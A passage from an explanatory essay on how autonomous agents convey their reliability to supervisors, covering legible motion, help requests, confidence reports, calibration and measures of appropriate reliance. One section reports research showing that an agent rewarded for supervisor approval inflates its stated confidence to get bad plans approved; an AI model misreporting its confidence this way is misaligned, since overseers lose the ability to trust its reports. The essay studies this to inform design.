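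Movement can also show what a robot is failing to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, considered a robot whose hand cannot move any further, for example because the cup is too heavy to lift. Their software calculates how the hand would have moved if the lift had succeeded, and makes the elbow, shoulder and base imitate that movement while the hand stays still. The robot raises its elbow quickly, lowers it at a normal speed and repeats this twice.

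Kwon and colleagues showed videos of five such tasks to 120 people. Half saw these attempts, and the others saw the robot repeatedly reach for the object and fail. Of those who saw the attempts, 95 per cent picked the right goal, against 60 per cent of the others, and they were also better at identifying the cause of the failure. When participants later compared both kinds of movement, they rated the robot that made the attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although neither robot had completed the task. The extra trust makes sense if it concerns how well the robot communicates, but not if people took the attempts as evidence of strength.

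In the survey's convoy example, the vehicle starts towards road A and then takes road B. The supervisor infers that it tried to take road A but could not. She might be wrong about the reason, since a vehicle avoiding the pursuer could move in much the same way. Kwon and colleagues' method covers only tasks where the hand cannot reach its target, so it cannot express a failure of perception, such as a camera that doesn't detect the road.

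### User interaction

Some agents use information from their users to do their tasks. In Sweet and Ahmed's game of cops and robbers, a person watching security cameras could type "nothing in the street", and the robot combined this with its own sensor data to update its estimate of its targets' locations. The convoy supervisor's sighting of the pursuer works in the same way. Such an assurance is fairly integral because the agent performs worse without the person's help.

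The agent can also decide when to ask for help. Kaupp and Makarenko built a navigation robot that asks a person only when the value of the information outweighs the burden of interrupting them. Suppose the convoy planner's best route has a 70 per cent chance of success, and the supervisor's answer would lead it, with equal probability, to a route with a 90 or a 75 per cent chance. Asking raises the average chance to 82.5 per cent, so the planner should ask if a gain of 12.5 percentage points is worth the supervisor's time. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses another rule for robots controlled by language models. The software computes a set of actions that contains the right one with a probability chosen by the user. The robot acts if the set contains only one action, and asks other robots or a person if it contains several.

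When a user knows that an agent asks for help when it has difficulty, its silence also becomes an assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed make this point about an assembly robot by Tellex and colleagues that requests help when it detects a failure. The risk is that the robot won't request help for a failure it doesn't detect. If its planner is confident but wrong, the robot stays silent, and the supervisor takes this to mean that the work is going well.

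Software agents now ask for help on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). This suggests that its questions track difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

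Remote help can also fall behind demand. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car may first request a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests spiked in December 2025 when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a backlog of requests built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A comment from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, adds that robotaxis were blocking one another, which remote staff may struggle to resolve if they handle each car separately.

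The checks had worked in smaller outages. They failed when many cars had the same problem at the same time, which is also when a supervisor of several convoys would receive questions from all of them at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This saves staff time but relies more on the cars' own judgement.

### Self-assessment

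A self-assessing agent estimates and reports the limits of its own abilities, usually without changing how it does the task. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a second model on an image classifier's mistakes to predict which new images the classifier would get wrong. Because the classifier itself can stay unchanged, this kind of assurance is nearer the supplemental end.

In the survey's convoy example, the vehicle reports its "solver quality", one component of Aitken's machine self-confidence. The software compares the new road network with earlier ones and estimates how close its plan is likely to be to the best possible one. The supervisor can conclude from a high rating that the planning method suits this network, but not that the convoy will escape. If every road out passes the pursuer, a perfect solver will find the best of several bad routes and still merit the top rating.

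### Information visualisation

Visualisation presents what an agent computes in a form users can grasp at a glance. It more often shows results and expected results than the agent's abilities, which self-assessment covers. Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its intended path onto the floor to show people nearby where it was about to go.

The convoy supervisor needs something less direct, because she has to know whether bad sensor data threaten the mission. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel" for this purpose. Its indicators show the uncertainty in each sensor and in the planning algorithm, and how it is likely to affect the quality of the output and the mission. She might see that rain has degraded one camera but that this hardly matters on the chosen route. It would take her a long time to learn from experience how a degraded sensor affects the mission.

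The panel depends on experts to specify how sensor uncertainty affects the mission. If they overlooked an effect of rain, the display will look just as reassuring as if they had been right. Plots that compress many variables into two, a common technique for showing machine-learning models, have a similar weakness. A strange road network can appear next to familiar ones if the compression drops the feature that makes it strange.

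### User assessment

At the supplemental end, the agent does little or no work to produce the assurance. It shows raw data or performs in view of the user, who draws her own conclusions. Suppose the convoy supervisor sees a high speedometer reading while the vehicle's position on the map stays the same. If her training covered this, she realises that the wheels are spinning and sends help.

This approach appeals to designers because they can add a gauge at any stage. Israelsen and Ahmed list four strong assumptions behind it:

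1. The user can form a good enough mental model of the agent on her own.
2. Different users have similar enough abilities and experience to draw the right conclusions.
3. No other compelling source of information confuses the picture.
4. Common cognitive biases do not interfere over long periods of use.

The assumptions are most plausible for trained staff, such as soldiers or factory operators, and least plausible for users of consumer products. The fourth assumption can fail even for experts. If a battery drains slowly for an hour and then quickly, a supervisor who has anchored on the slow rate will expect more range than the vehicle has.

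Evidence suggests that users learn from watching. When Desai and colleagues had people search a building with a robot whose reliability varied, the time people left it in autonomous mode varied with its reliability. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary.

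This fits the first assumption. However, the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and users who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. It counts against the second assumption, because new and experienced users apparently respond differently to the same display.

### How well the scale works

Israelsen and Ahmed's survey shows that the classes overlap. They discuss the cautious vehicles of Kahn and colleagues under both value alignment and self-assessment, because the software estimates its uncertainty and then acts on it. The same estimate could belong to other classes on the scale, depending on how the designer uses it. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide when a driving agent should ask an expert, which falls under user interaction.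 A designer could also plot the estimate on a map or print it as a raw number.

A single movement can belong to two classes as well. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that infers a person's goal and helps her carry it out. Its motion reveals which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes over signals how confident it is. This combines human-like behaviour with self-assessment. Overlap does little harm if designers treat the classes as a list of options, and one vehicle can have an aligned planner, a readable model and a speedometer.

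More seriously, some classes seem to be in the wrong place. By the survey's definition, an assurance is supplemental if the agent performs equally well without it. Kwon and colleagues' robot fails to lift the cup whether or not it raises its elbow, so the gesture is supplemental, yet human-like behaviour comes third from the integral end. Interpretable models raise a similar question. The convoy vehicle needs its decision tree, but not the window in which the supervisor reads it. The assurance is therefore integral if it is the tree itself, but supplemental if it is the supervisor's access to the tree.

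Engineers can sometimes add an integrated assurance after the rest of the system is built. Manchingal and colleagues' classifier changes how a racing car drives, but a team could add it to a car that already works. It runs alongside the car's existing perception software and adjusts the speed request just before the request reaches the vehicle.

The scale is also a poor guide to how strongly an assurance affects the user. Even the most deeply integrated behaviour has no effect on a supervisor who doesn't notice it. Legible motion had a small effect in Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, while in the RoboLeader experiments described earlier, adding one item to a display, the age of the information, cancelled the benefit of giving reasons. The tasks are too different to compare the sizes of these effects directly, but the results don't support the idea that deeper assurances influence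 people more.

Integral assurances do have the advantage of working even when she isn't paying attention. If she is answering a radio call when the vehicle reaches an unfamiliar road, its caution still protects the convoy, but a warning on her screen doesn't help until she looks at it.

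## How can one tell whether an assurance works?

In the first RoboLeader experiment, stating the age of the information raised participants' reported trust but worsened their choice of routes. A researcher who measured only one of these would have judged the extra information a success or a failure, depending on which they chose.

### Asking users and watching them

Researchers can measure self-reported trust by asking users how far they trust an agent, usually on a rating scale. Alternatively, they can record trust-related behaviour, such as how many plans a supervisor approves or how long she leaves the vehicle in autonomous mode. Israelsen and Ahmed consider behaviour the more objective measure. People's ratings are not always consistent, and people may feel different levels of trust but behave in much the same way.

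In the feedback experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. Their reported trust tended to rise without a matching change in behaviour.

In the same work, students who had seen the aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable. When they learned why it might err, their trust and reliance both rose, even when this was unwarranted. Neither measure would have shown that the increase was unwarranted without a record of how well the aid performed.

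Israelsen and Ahmed prefer to calibrate behaviour rather than trust because behaviour is concrete and measurable. Nobody can measure trust directly, and indirect measurements reflect the respondent's biases. For example, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) found that users who had better outcomes with an agent later rated it higher on benevolence and integrity as well as ability. If two supervisors approve the same plan and only one convoy escapes, by luck, the supervisor of that convoy may think her planner is more honest.

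Self-reports are useful because they can help explain why behaviour changed, since trust is only one influence on it, as Lee and See point out. If a supervisor approves fewer plans after an engineer adds a new display, she may trust the planner less, be too busy to read the display, or overrate her own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how much participants overrate themselves by asking how many answers they got right and subtracting the true number. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the engineer can't tell from the number of approvals which one applies.

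A user's behaviour may also not show clearly what the user trusts. Suppose the planner reports a 30 per cent chance of escape and the supervisor rejects the plan. Her decision looks like distrust, but she may have made it because she trusts the report completely.

This ambiguity bears on a dispute about whether a system's features affect people's behaviour through trust. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey notes that some researchers define trust as the behaviour itself, while others separate the two and recommend subjective measures. He adds that several studies that took account of the order of events failed to confirm that trust was the link. If those results hold up, they count against Israelsen's claim that assurances change behaviour only through trust. A supervisor who sees a low escape probability, for example, might not approve that plan, yet her attitude to the planner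 might stay the same. Self-reports are still worth collecting, but evaluators should judge whether the assurance worked by behaviour and its results.

### A hundred plans

Suppose the convoy planner proposes 100 plans, of which 70 would succeed and 30 would fail. Without a report of the chance of escape, the supervisor approves 90 plans, including 20 that fail. With the report, she approves 72, including 7 that fail.

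| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 90 | 72 |
| False approvals (bad plans approved) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| False rejections (good plans rejected) | 0 of 70 (0%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Cost, if a failure costs 10 and a missed success costs 1 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 7 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 75 |

The report prevents 13 failures and causes 5 missed successes. With the values assumed here, it is clearly worth having, and it remains so unless a missed success is more than 2.6 times as bad as a failure. That is hard to imagine for a convoy with a pursuer nearby. It could be true of an agent that proposes cheap laboratory experiments, where missing a discovery is far worse than wasting an afternoon.

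A trust questionnaire could miss the improvement. Suppose the supervisor rates her trust in each plan out of 10. Without the report, she gives 7.5 to the plans she approves and 2.5 to those she rejects, for an average of 7 across all plans. With the report, she gives 8.4 and 3.4, but she also rejects more plans, so the average is still 7.

The number of approvals is not a much better measure. Approving 72 plans, which is close to the number of good ones, doesn't show that she now relies on the planner about the right amount. If she approved 72 plans at random, about 22 of them would fail on average. The report improved her choice of plans, which the number of approvals doesn't measure.

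Outside a simulator, part of this table would be missing, because a rejected plan never runs and nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. Mission records would show the fall from 20 failures to 7 but not the 5 good plans that the supervisor rejected. An assurance that merely frightened her into rejecting almost every plan would also look excellent in those records. To count false rejections, researchers need simulated missions or other tasks where they know the right answer.

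### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes this definition from earlier work and reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in people advised by AI. The review excludes studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds because of it.

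Those simpler measures record how much people rely on an AI, but not whether that reliance is appropriate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses two of them. The *switch fraction* is how often people switch from their initial answer to the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Suppose the supervisor thinks the pursuer is 10 kilometres away, then settles on 7 after seeing the planner's estimate of 6. She has moved three-quarters of the way to the planner's estimate, but whether she was right to do so depends on where the pursuer actually is.

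Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure that takes account of whether the person or the AI was right. The person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when either the person's first decision or the advice is correct, but not both.

| | The person switches | The person does not switch |
|---|---|---|
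| The advice is right and her first decision was wrong | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| The advice is wrong and her first decision was right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two scores follow from the counts:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

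Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the person accepts. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful ones that she resists.

Suppose supervisors A and B each disagree with the planner's advice on 40 plans, and the advice is right on 25 of them. Each switches 29 times, so both have a switch fraction of 0.725. Supervisor A switches on 20 of the 25 plans where the advice is right and on 9 of the 15 where it is wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8 and her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Supervisor B is much better at deciding when to follow the advice. She switches on all 25 and on only 4 of the 15, so her scores are 1 and 0.73.

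*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, also uses the ratio of the rate at which people follow right advice to the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Supervisor A's ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and supervisor B's is 3.75. A supervisor who switched at random would score about 1, however often she switched. But the ratio can be high even for people who rarely follow advice. A supervisor who followed 5 of the 25 right pieces of advice and 1 of the 15 wrong ones would score 3, despite rejecting most of the right advice.

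These scores require an initial decision to compare with the final one. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an initial decision first, but a convoy supervisor will usually see a plan and its escape probability together. Asking her to decide first might also make her more reluctant to change her mind. The scores leave out cases where she and the planner make the same mistake from the start, and they treat every error as equally serious. For the convoy, a table of false approvals and false rejections, weighted by their consequences, is more relevant.

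Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which the intervention had a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Most participants were novices, so trained supervisors might respond differently. Even so, designers have little reason to assume that an assurance will help just because it looks sensible.

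### Warranted and unwarranted trust

A user's trust can be at the right level for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep to a *contract*, a particular behaviour that the user counts on in a given context. One contract for the planner might be that at least four in five of the plans it rates highly will succeed on road networks like the ones it was built for. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness, its ability to keep the contract, causes the trust, and *unwarranted* if something else does.

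This suggests an experiment in which researchers change the system's trustworthiness and see whether the user's trust changes too. In a simulator, they could make the planner worse at estimating where the pursuer is without changing the display. If the supervisor trusted it just as much as before, her trust would have to come from something other than its ability, perhaps the smooth graphics.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust and allows that trust may be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose a soothing voice persuades the supervisor to trust a planner that happens to be very good. Her trust matches its ability, and her approvals will probably turn out well. If a software update then introduces a fault, she keeps approving plans because the voice is as soothing as before.

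An assurance that only raises trust has not succeeded. The voice would raise her trust equally whether the planner was good or bad, so it can't help her tell which she has. Raising trust is useful when she has been rejecting good plans, but an assurance that works should also lower her trust when the planner is about to fail.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. An explanation then shows that it is more likely to be right on some kinds of case than on others. The user can now trust it on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on seeing which patterns separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, the escape probability helped the supervisor sort the planner's 100 plans without improving the planner itself.

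The causal test does not show whether a person trusts a system the right amount. For example, a supervisor's trust might fall from 95 to 90 per cent when the planner's success rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The planner's ability affects her trust somewhat, but she still trusts the planner far too much. Researchers therefore need to check the level of trust as well as its cause.

### Agents that adapt their assurances

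All these measurements could in principle happen while the agent is working, so that it could change an assurance that was having the wrong effect. In 2019, Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no agent that did this. In *CRiDiT* (2026), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi describe several partial steps since then, including models that try to predict a user's behaviour and spot miscalibrated trust early. They think such methods usually handle a single part of the problem, such as explanation or prediction, in isolation, and they built a testbed that combines the parts in a working chatbot.

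CRiDiT keeps two running estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. H represents the user's trust. It depends mostly on whether she accepts each answer, with a smaller contribution from her ratings. M represents how far the chatbot deserves trust, given evidence such as known flaws. The software computes

Δ = H − M

and compares this gap with a threshold of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. A gap above the threshold counts as overtrust, and the screen displays a warning to check the output carefully. A gap below minus the threshold counts as "under-trust", and the message says that the system generally performs well. The chatbot may also receive an extra instruction, called a prompt, to correct or explain something in its answer.

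Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 recorded steps. The warnings did very little, as trust (H) was at least as likely to change when no warning appeared. When a warning appeared without a prompt, H changed on 5 of 26 overtrust steps and 12 of 38 under-trust steps, or 17 of 64 (about 27 per cent) in total. By design, no warning appears when the gap is within the threshold. On 29 such steps without a prompt, H changed on 10 (about 34 per cent).

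When a prompt accompanied the warning, H changed on 19 of 21 steps, rising on 14 and falling on 5. This is a much larger response, but it doesn't show that the prompts caused the changes, because a hidden human operator chose when to intervene. Of the 21 interventions, 8 came within two steps of a fall in trust, and people whose trust had just fallen may have been about to change their minds anyway.

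A change in trust is also not always an improvement. On four overtrust steps, the chatbot added an explanation that gave more context but corrected nothing. H rose on three of these steps, which is the wrong direction for someone who already trusts too much, and the gap narrowed on only one. The gap narrowed on all six overtrust steps where the chatbot corrected an answer, but H rose on three of those too. The gap narrowed because the corrections raised M. The user got a better answer, but this does not show that she got better at noticing bad ones.

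The operators also introduced flaws deliberately, which makes the study a rough version of the causal test for warranted trust. H did not change after 16 of the 25 times they did this. Small doubts may not have affected H, since it depends mainly on a yes-or-no decision. But if the users had been judging the chatbot by the quality of its answers, more of them would probably have reacted.

CRiDiT's estimate of its own trustworthiness was poor too. This estimate, M, started at 0.925 in every session because the underlying model had scored that on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, and all 15 sessions were classed as "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered anything. A high score on general questions is weak evidence that a chatbot will handle a particular legal dispute well, so telling a cautious lawyer to rely on it more could make her trust less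 appropriate. During the sessions, the human operator supplied the evidence for M by judging how serious each event was.

Timing also distorted the gap. At one point in a legal session, H was 0.876 and M was 0.730, a gap of 0.146 that already counted as overtrust. The operator then entered a flaw before the user had seen the answer, which lowered M to 0.492 and widened the gap to 0.384. For one step, the user's recorded overtrust more than doubled because of a flaw she had no way of knowing about. Once she had seen and rated the answer, H fell to 0.650 and the gap narrowed to 0.158.

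Ding and colleagues plan to replace the hidden operator with automatic evidence and to choose interventions at random, which would let them test the interventions' effects properly. They also want to record what each estimate is based on, because Δ alone does not show whether a mismatch comes from the user or the machine. An adaptive convoy planner would need the same information. If it overestimated its own ability, it would classify the supervisor's justified doubts as under-trust and try to reduce them.

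## How can an agent state how well it will perform?

CRiDiT's first estimate of its own trustworthiness was a score on a general knowledge test. An agent can instead make a statement about the particular task it is about to do. A *confidence report* gives a chance of success, such as "80 per cent likely to escape". A *guarantee* puts a limit on failure and gives the conditions under which it holds, such as "at most 10 per cent of missions will fail, if the roads and the pursuer are like those in the test missions".

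A single failed mission doesn't refute either statement. The supervisor could check them only against a long run of missions, which she usually doesn't have when she must decide, so she depends on how the agent arrived at its figure.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

An agent can be unsure for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as false alarms from the ground sensors, and more training missions won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. It is high when the agent has learned from few cases like the present one, and more data can reduce it.

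Designers can estimate the second kind by training several models on different samples of the data, as Kahn and colleagues did for their cautious car. Suppose the convoy's designer trains five. On a familiar road network, all five estimate a 60 per cent chance of escape. On an unfamiliar one, their estimates are 95, 90, 60, 35 and 20 per cent, which also average 60. If the planner reports only "60 per cent", the supervisor can't tell whether the odds are known and she has to decide whether to accept them, or whether nobody really knows the odds and she might do better to send someone to scout the roads first.

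Israelsen and Ahmed mistakenly reverse these labels in their survey. When describing work by Kendall and Gal on image recognition, they use "epistemic" for uncertainty from the input and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from the model, the opposite of usage in the machine-learning literature.

### Calibrated probability and the Brier score

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs. Of all the missions that the planner rates at 80 per cent, 80 per cent should succeed. The usual way to score such reports is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

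B = (1/n) Σ (r − y)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a planner reports a 0.8 chance of success for each of ten missions, and five succeed. Each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64)/10 = 0.34. The planner is probably overconfident, because if the true chance had been 80 per cent each time, five or fewer successes would occur in only about 3 per cent of such sets of ten missions.

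A second planner that reports 0.5 for all ten missions scores 0.25. It beats the first planner and is calibrated, since half the missions succeed, but it doesn't help the supervisor choose between missions. A third planner reports 0.8 for five missions, of which four succeed, and 0.2 for the other five, of which one succeeds.

| Reports | Successes | Brier score | Calibrated? | Separates good missions from bad? |
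|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.34 | No | No |
| 0.5 for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | 4 of 5 and 1 of 5 | 0.16 | Yes | Yes, mostly |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between knowing the average error rate (calibration) and knowing which answers are wrong (discrimination). It cites several studies in which the two were only weakly correlated. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The planner that always reports 0.5 scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the third planner scores 0.8. As the example of the hundred plans showed, the supervisor needs discrimination most.

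The Brier score has a useful mathematical property. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score for a report r is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when r = p. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here. For the first planner, r = 0.8 and p = 0.5 give 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, where the 0.09 comes from its overconfidence.

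Israelsen and colleagues point out that a planner can have a good Brier score even when the vehicle performs badly. If the planner reports a zero chance of success for each of ten missions and all ten fail, its score is perfect.

### How a planner calculates its chance of success

Israelsen and colleagues explain the calculation for a doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang, a lighter version of the convoy example. Once the planner has a policy, it tests it in its own model of the world. For the convoy, the software would place the pursuer at random according to its current estimate, use the policy to choose an action, and draw the movements of the vehicle and the pursuer from the probabilities in the model. It would repeat the last two steps until the convoy escaped or the pursuer caught it, before starting a new run. If the convoy escapes in 850 of 1,000 runs, the planner reports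 an 85 per cent chance of escape.

A low figure may mean only that the task is hard. When Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the best possible policy for one road network, the truck reached its destination slightly less often than the gang caught it.

More simulations make the figure more precise. With 1,000 runs and a result near 85 per cent, the typical sampling error is about one percentage point, and with 10,000 runs it is less than half a point. But more runs can't correct errors in the model. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. If the convoy's model still has the pursuer roaming at random, the simulated convoy will cross the narrow bridge safely in most runs, and the planner could report 85 per cent with a small margin of error when the true chance is 40 per cent.

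The agent can detect some of these mistakes during the mission by comparing the movements it observes with the model's predictions. It recalculates if the observed movements were very unlikely according to the model. But by then the convoy has already left, and if a pursuer is lying in ambush, the sensors may detect nothing unexpected until the convoy arrives.

An agent can also forecast poor performance because its planner hasn't found a good policy. In a road network with several escape routes, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the planning software before it had settled on a good policy, and every simulated outcome was poor. The forecast was correct for that policy, but the road network didn't cause the poor outcomes. A supervisor who saw only the forecast might cancel a mission when the planner needed more computing time, so they recommend reporting solver quality, described earlier, alongside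 the forecast.

Some confidence scores aren't probabilities at all. Israelsen and colleagues choose a minimum acceptable outcome and calculate the average gain above it, G, and the average shortfall below it, L, over all the simulated runs. In its simplest form, their score is

(G − L)/(G + L)

which runs from −1 to 1. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, give the convoy planner 1,000 points for an escape and −1,000 for a capture, with a small deduction for each time step. Leaving out the time deduction and setting the minimum at zero, a five-in-six chance of escape gives a score of 0.67. But so does an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5, one of the test cases in the later paper. A supervisor who sees 0.67 can't tell an 83 per cent chance of success from a coin toss with favourable stakes. For tasks that simply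 succeed or fail, a version of the score that counts only the probabilities avoids this problem.

### When a high report earns a reward

The convoy planner gains nothing from a high number, because its software only counts simulated escapes. An agent trained by reward might gain something. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider an agent that earns one reward for accurate confidence and another for acting with a supervisor's approval, when approval depends on the confidence it reports. With the Brier score as the accuracy reward, the agent's payoff, apart from a constant, is

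−w_C (r − p)² + w_A · q(r) · R

Here q(r) is the chance of approval after a report of r, R is the value of the task, and the weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and autonomy count.

Suppose the supervisor approves any plan rated 0.8 or higher, with R = 1, w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2. If a plan's true chance of success is 0.5, an honest report scores 0, because she rejects the plan. A report of 0.8 loses 0.3² = 0.09 for inaccuracy but gains 0.2 for approval, so it scores 0.11. Reporting 0.8 also beats honesty for every other plan whose true chance lies between about 0.35 and 0.8. The supervisor would therefore see many plans rated exactly 0.8, and many of them would be bad.

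Lovén and colleagues prove that no such agent can be fully calibrated, fully autonomous and as helpful as possible all at once when some tasks exceed what it can do reliably. Their experiments on three families of language models found the predicted inflation. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because training moves the agent towards whatever is rewarded. One solution they identify is to separate the roles, so that whatever produces the report has no stake in the approval. The convoy planner already works this way, provided that its designers don't later tune the simulation to get more plans approved.

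### Do confidence reports help people decide?

Israelsen tested reports of this kind on 255 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated version of the doughnut truck. Each person saw 40 delivery problems and decided each time whether to send the truck. Some saw a report on the expected outcome, some a report on solver quality, some both and some neither. Their pay rose with successful deliveries, fell sharply when the gang caught the truck, and fell slightly when they cancelled a delivery.

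According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), either report, or both together, strongly improved people's scores, but had a weaker positive effect on trust and almost none on the time people took. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign that people had adjusted their expectations to the truck's real ability. The scores are better evidence for this than the trust ratings. Another experiment they cite, which also compared real reports with randomly generated ones, had similar findings. This suggests that the content of the reports matters as well as their presence.

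The conditions were favourable, however. Israelsen and Ahmed note that research on these two reports has assumed that the rest of the system is ideal, for example that the planner's model describes the task perfectly. The participants also had little other information to rely on.

Language models are a harder case, because the confidence they state can be far from their accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on difficult questions with ten possible answers. The models answered only 16 to 29 per cent correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models computed for their answers. These were weak models, and the gap may be smaller for the best ones. Even so, the computed probabilities were more informative than the stated confidence.

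Wording that reflects a model's internal confidence can help people judge its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

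Even an accurate figure can mislead people who don't know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The convoy planner could avoid some of this confusion by reporting that "about 80 of 100 missions like this one would reach the exit without capture", which specifies what the 80 per cent refers to.

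Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. This is a very small difference. Numerical indicators showed either 85 or 30 per cent confidence, a gap that should matter a good deal to someone about to take the drug.

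When participants learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging, and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. The fall may have been larger after high confidence partly because high confidence had raised trust beforehand. A planner that deliberately reports a 60 per cent chance of success for missions with an 80 per cent chance will also lead its supervisor to cancel good ones.

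In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Showing a single confidence score for the whole answer did not improve accuracy. People who saw the score were right 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

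More detailed information didn't improve accuracy either, though it changed what people did. Shading the words that the model was unsure of raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and the study found no evidence that the rise was larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Another group saw a diagram with a separate score for each step of the reasoning. They followed the AI's links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people with no scores, and searched the web less often. People seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking, although its scores came from the same model as the answers.

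The results of the doughnut experiment and the medical one are consistent. The truck's report came from simulations with a suitable model, while GPT-4o mini just stated a number, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that such numbers are often overconfident. Participants in the medical study could also look things up, so they needed the score less. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two other studies in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved accuracy. A report's usefulness seems to depend first on how well it distinguishes good answers from bad, and better presentation can't make up for a failure to do so.

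### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses the past errors of almost any predictor to turn its output into a guarantee. Suppose the convoy planner predicts how long each mission will take, and the supervisor wants an upper limit that missions exceed at most 10 per cent of the time.

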